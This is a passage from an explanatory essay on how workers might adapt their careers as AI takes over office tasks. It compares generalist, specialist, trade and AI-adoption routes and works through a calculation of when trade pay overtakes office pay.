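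Garicano looks for jobs that are hard to split up, which he and his co-authors call "messy", but he warns that messiness alone doesn't protect a job. Every visitor wants something different from a receptionist, yet a kiosk can still replace her because the thinking involved is easy. His safest group includes entrepreneurs, senior managers and the "implementers" who do adoption work, rebuilding an organisation around a new technology. A 22-year-old can't start out as a trusted senior manager. The closest she can get is a first job where she works with clients and colleagues early, even if it pays less than one she could do alone at a screen.

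In Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, the economist Noah Smith expects three groups to dominate work in the near future: a few specialists whose tasks have to stay together, many small businesses run by one or a few people with AI agents, and a large number of generalists. The generalists would fill whatever gaps AI leaves, much as Japanese "salarymen" used to rotate from personnel to accounting to product design. Smith assumes that AI will stay unreliable in ways nobody can predict. If it becomes reliable, there will be few gaps to fill. A generalist also depends heavily on one employer, because what she knows best is how her company works and whom to ask.

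The choice between these strategies depends on how fast AI takes over office work. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) divides forecasters into three groups. The alarmed expect AI to do most white-collar tasks within about a decade and create too few new jobs. The patient expect the change to take several decades, and the excited expect AI to create more work than it removes. Todd's advice best suits the alarmed view. Long professional training is a much better investment if the patient are right.

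### When does a trade overtake an office job?

The fourth strategy is to learn a trade. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd said it doesn't make much sense for a student who could go into consulting to become a plumber. Office pay may fall and plumbers' pay may rise, but office pay starts so much higher that it could take a long time for plumbers to earn more.

Suppose an office job pays $100,000 and falls by 3% a year, while a trade pays $60,000 and rises by 3% a year. After t years they pay the same when:

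100,000 × 0.97^t = 60,000 × 1.03^t

This gives t = ln(100/60) / ln(1.03/0.97), or about 8.5 years, when both pay about $77,000. The office worker is still ahead in total earnings at that point, and stays ahead for about 18 years. Faster change brings both dates forward:

| Yearly fall in office pay and rise in trade pay | Trade pays more per year after | Trade has paid more in total after |
|---|---|---|
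| 1% | 26 years | 52 years |
| 3% | 8.5 years | 18 years |
| 5% | 5 years | 11 years |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 6 years |

The table assumes that both people are already trained. A school leaver has to train first, and that can reverse the answer. Suppose the office job needs a four-year degree, while the trade needs a four-year apprenticeship at half pay. With pay in both jobs changing by 3% a year, the apprentice earns about $125,000 during training and the student nothing. When they qualify, the office job pays $21,000 a year more, but this lead shrinks every year and adds up to only about $58,000 before trade pay overtakes office pay, so the graduate never catches up, even before paying tuition fees. If pay in both jobs stayed flat, she would catch up three years after graduating. If training took eight years, it would end about six months before trade pay overtook office pay.

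On the same numbers, however, moving to a trade is a poor choice for someone already in an office job. A 45-year-old accountant on $100,000 who left to become an apprentice would be about 66 before she broke even. She would do better to stay and move towards the parts of her work that are hard for AI, which is also what Todd recommends to the would-be consultant. He thinks the case for a trade has become stronger for people who were already undecided between college and a trade.

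A bottleneck can lose its value suddenly, in a trade as well as in an office, rather than by the example's 3% a year. The example also assumes that the graduate gets the $100,000 job. If at least two-thirds of graduates miss out and earn $40,000 instead, graduates earn no more on average than the tradesperson, even from the start.

### Adoption work inside a job or as a job

There are two ways into adoption work. A claims handler can become the person who gets AI working in her own department, or an engineer can take a specialist job deploying AI for one customer after another.

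The specialist learns how to connect systems and test AI, and sees how many organisations work. Other AI companies will pay for that experience, so she can change employers easily. But she never stays at any one of them long enough to learn claims handling properly, and a fall in spending on AI deployment would hit all her possible employers at once. She would then have to rely on being a good software engineer when AI writes much of the software.

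Higher pay makes up for some of this risk. The median advertised salary for forward-deployed engineers is about $43,000 higher than for other software engineers. Six months without work would cost an engineer on an ordinary salary about $72,000, which the extra pay would cover in less than two years. If half of the extra pay reflects greater experience, covering that loss would take more than three years.

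The claims handler learns which mistakes matter, who has to approve a change and how to persuade her colleagues to make it. If demand for adoption work falls, she can go back to handling claims. This route is also easier for beginners, because they don't need anyone to hire them as AI experts. 80,000 Hours puts deploying AI first on its list of skills that help in any career. It cites research by the economist David Deming showing that jobs needing both technical and social skills have grown most.

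This route may not pay much more than her present job. Humlum and Vestergaard, whom Noahpinion quotes, found that Danish employers had added AI integration and oversight to existing jobs, but average earnings had not changed. Workers who took up AI tended to move into better-paid occupations, but too few moved to raise the average. These results cover only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, before companies began using AI agents widely.

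Her fallback is also less safe than it looks, because the better she does the adoption work, the fewer claims will need a handler. She would be safer if she also learned to handle appeals and disputed claims, which people are likely to keep doing for longer. The specialist could also protect herself by staying in one industry, so that after several insurance projects she knew enough about claims for an insurer to hire her permanently.
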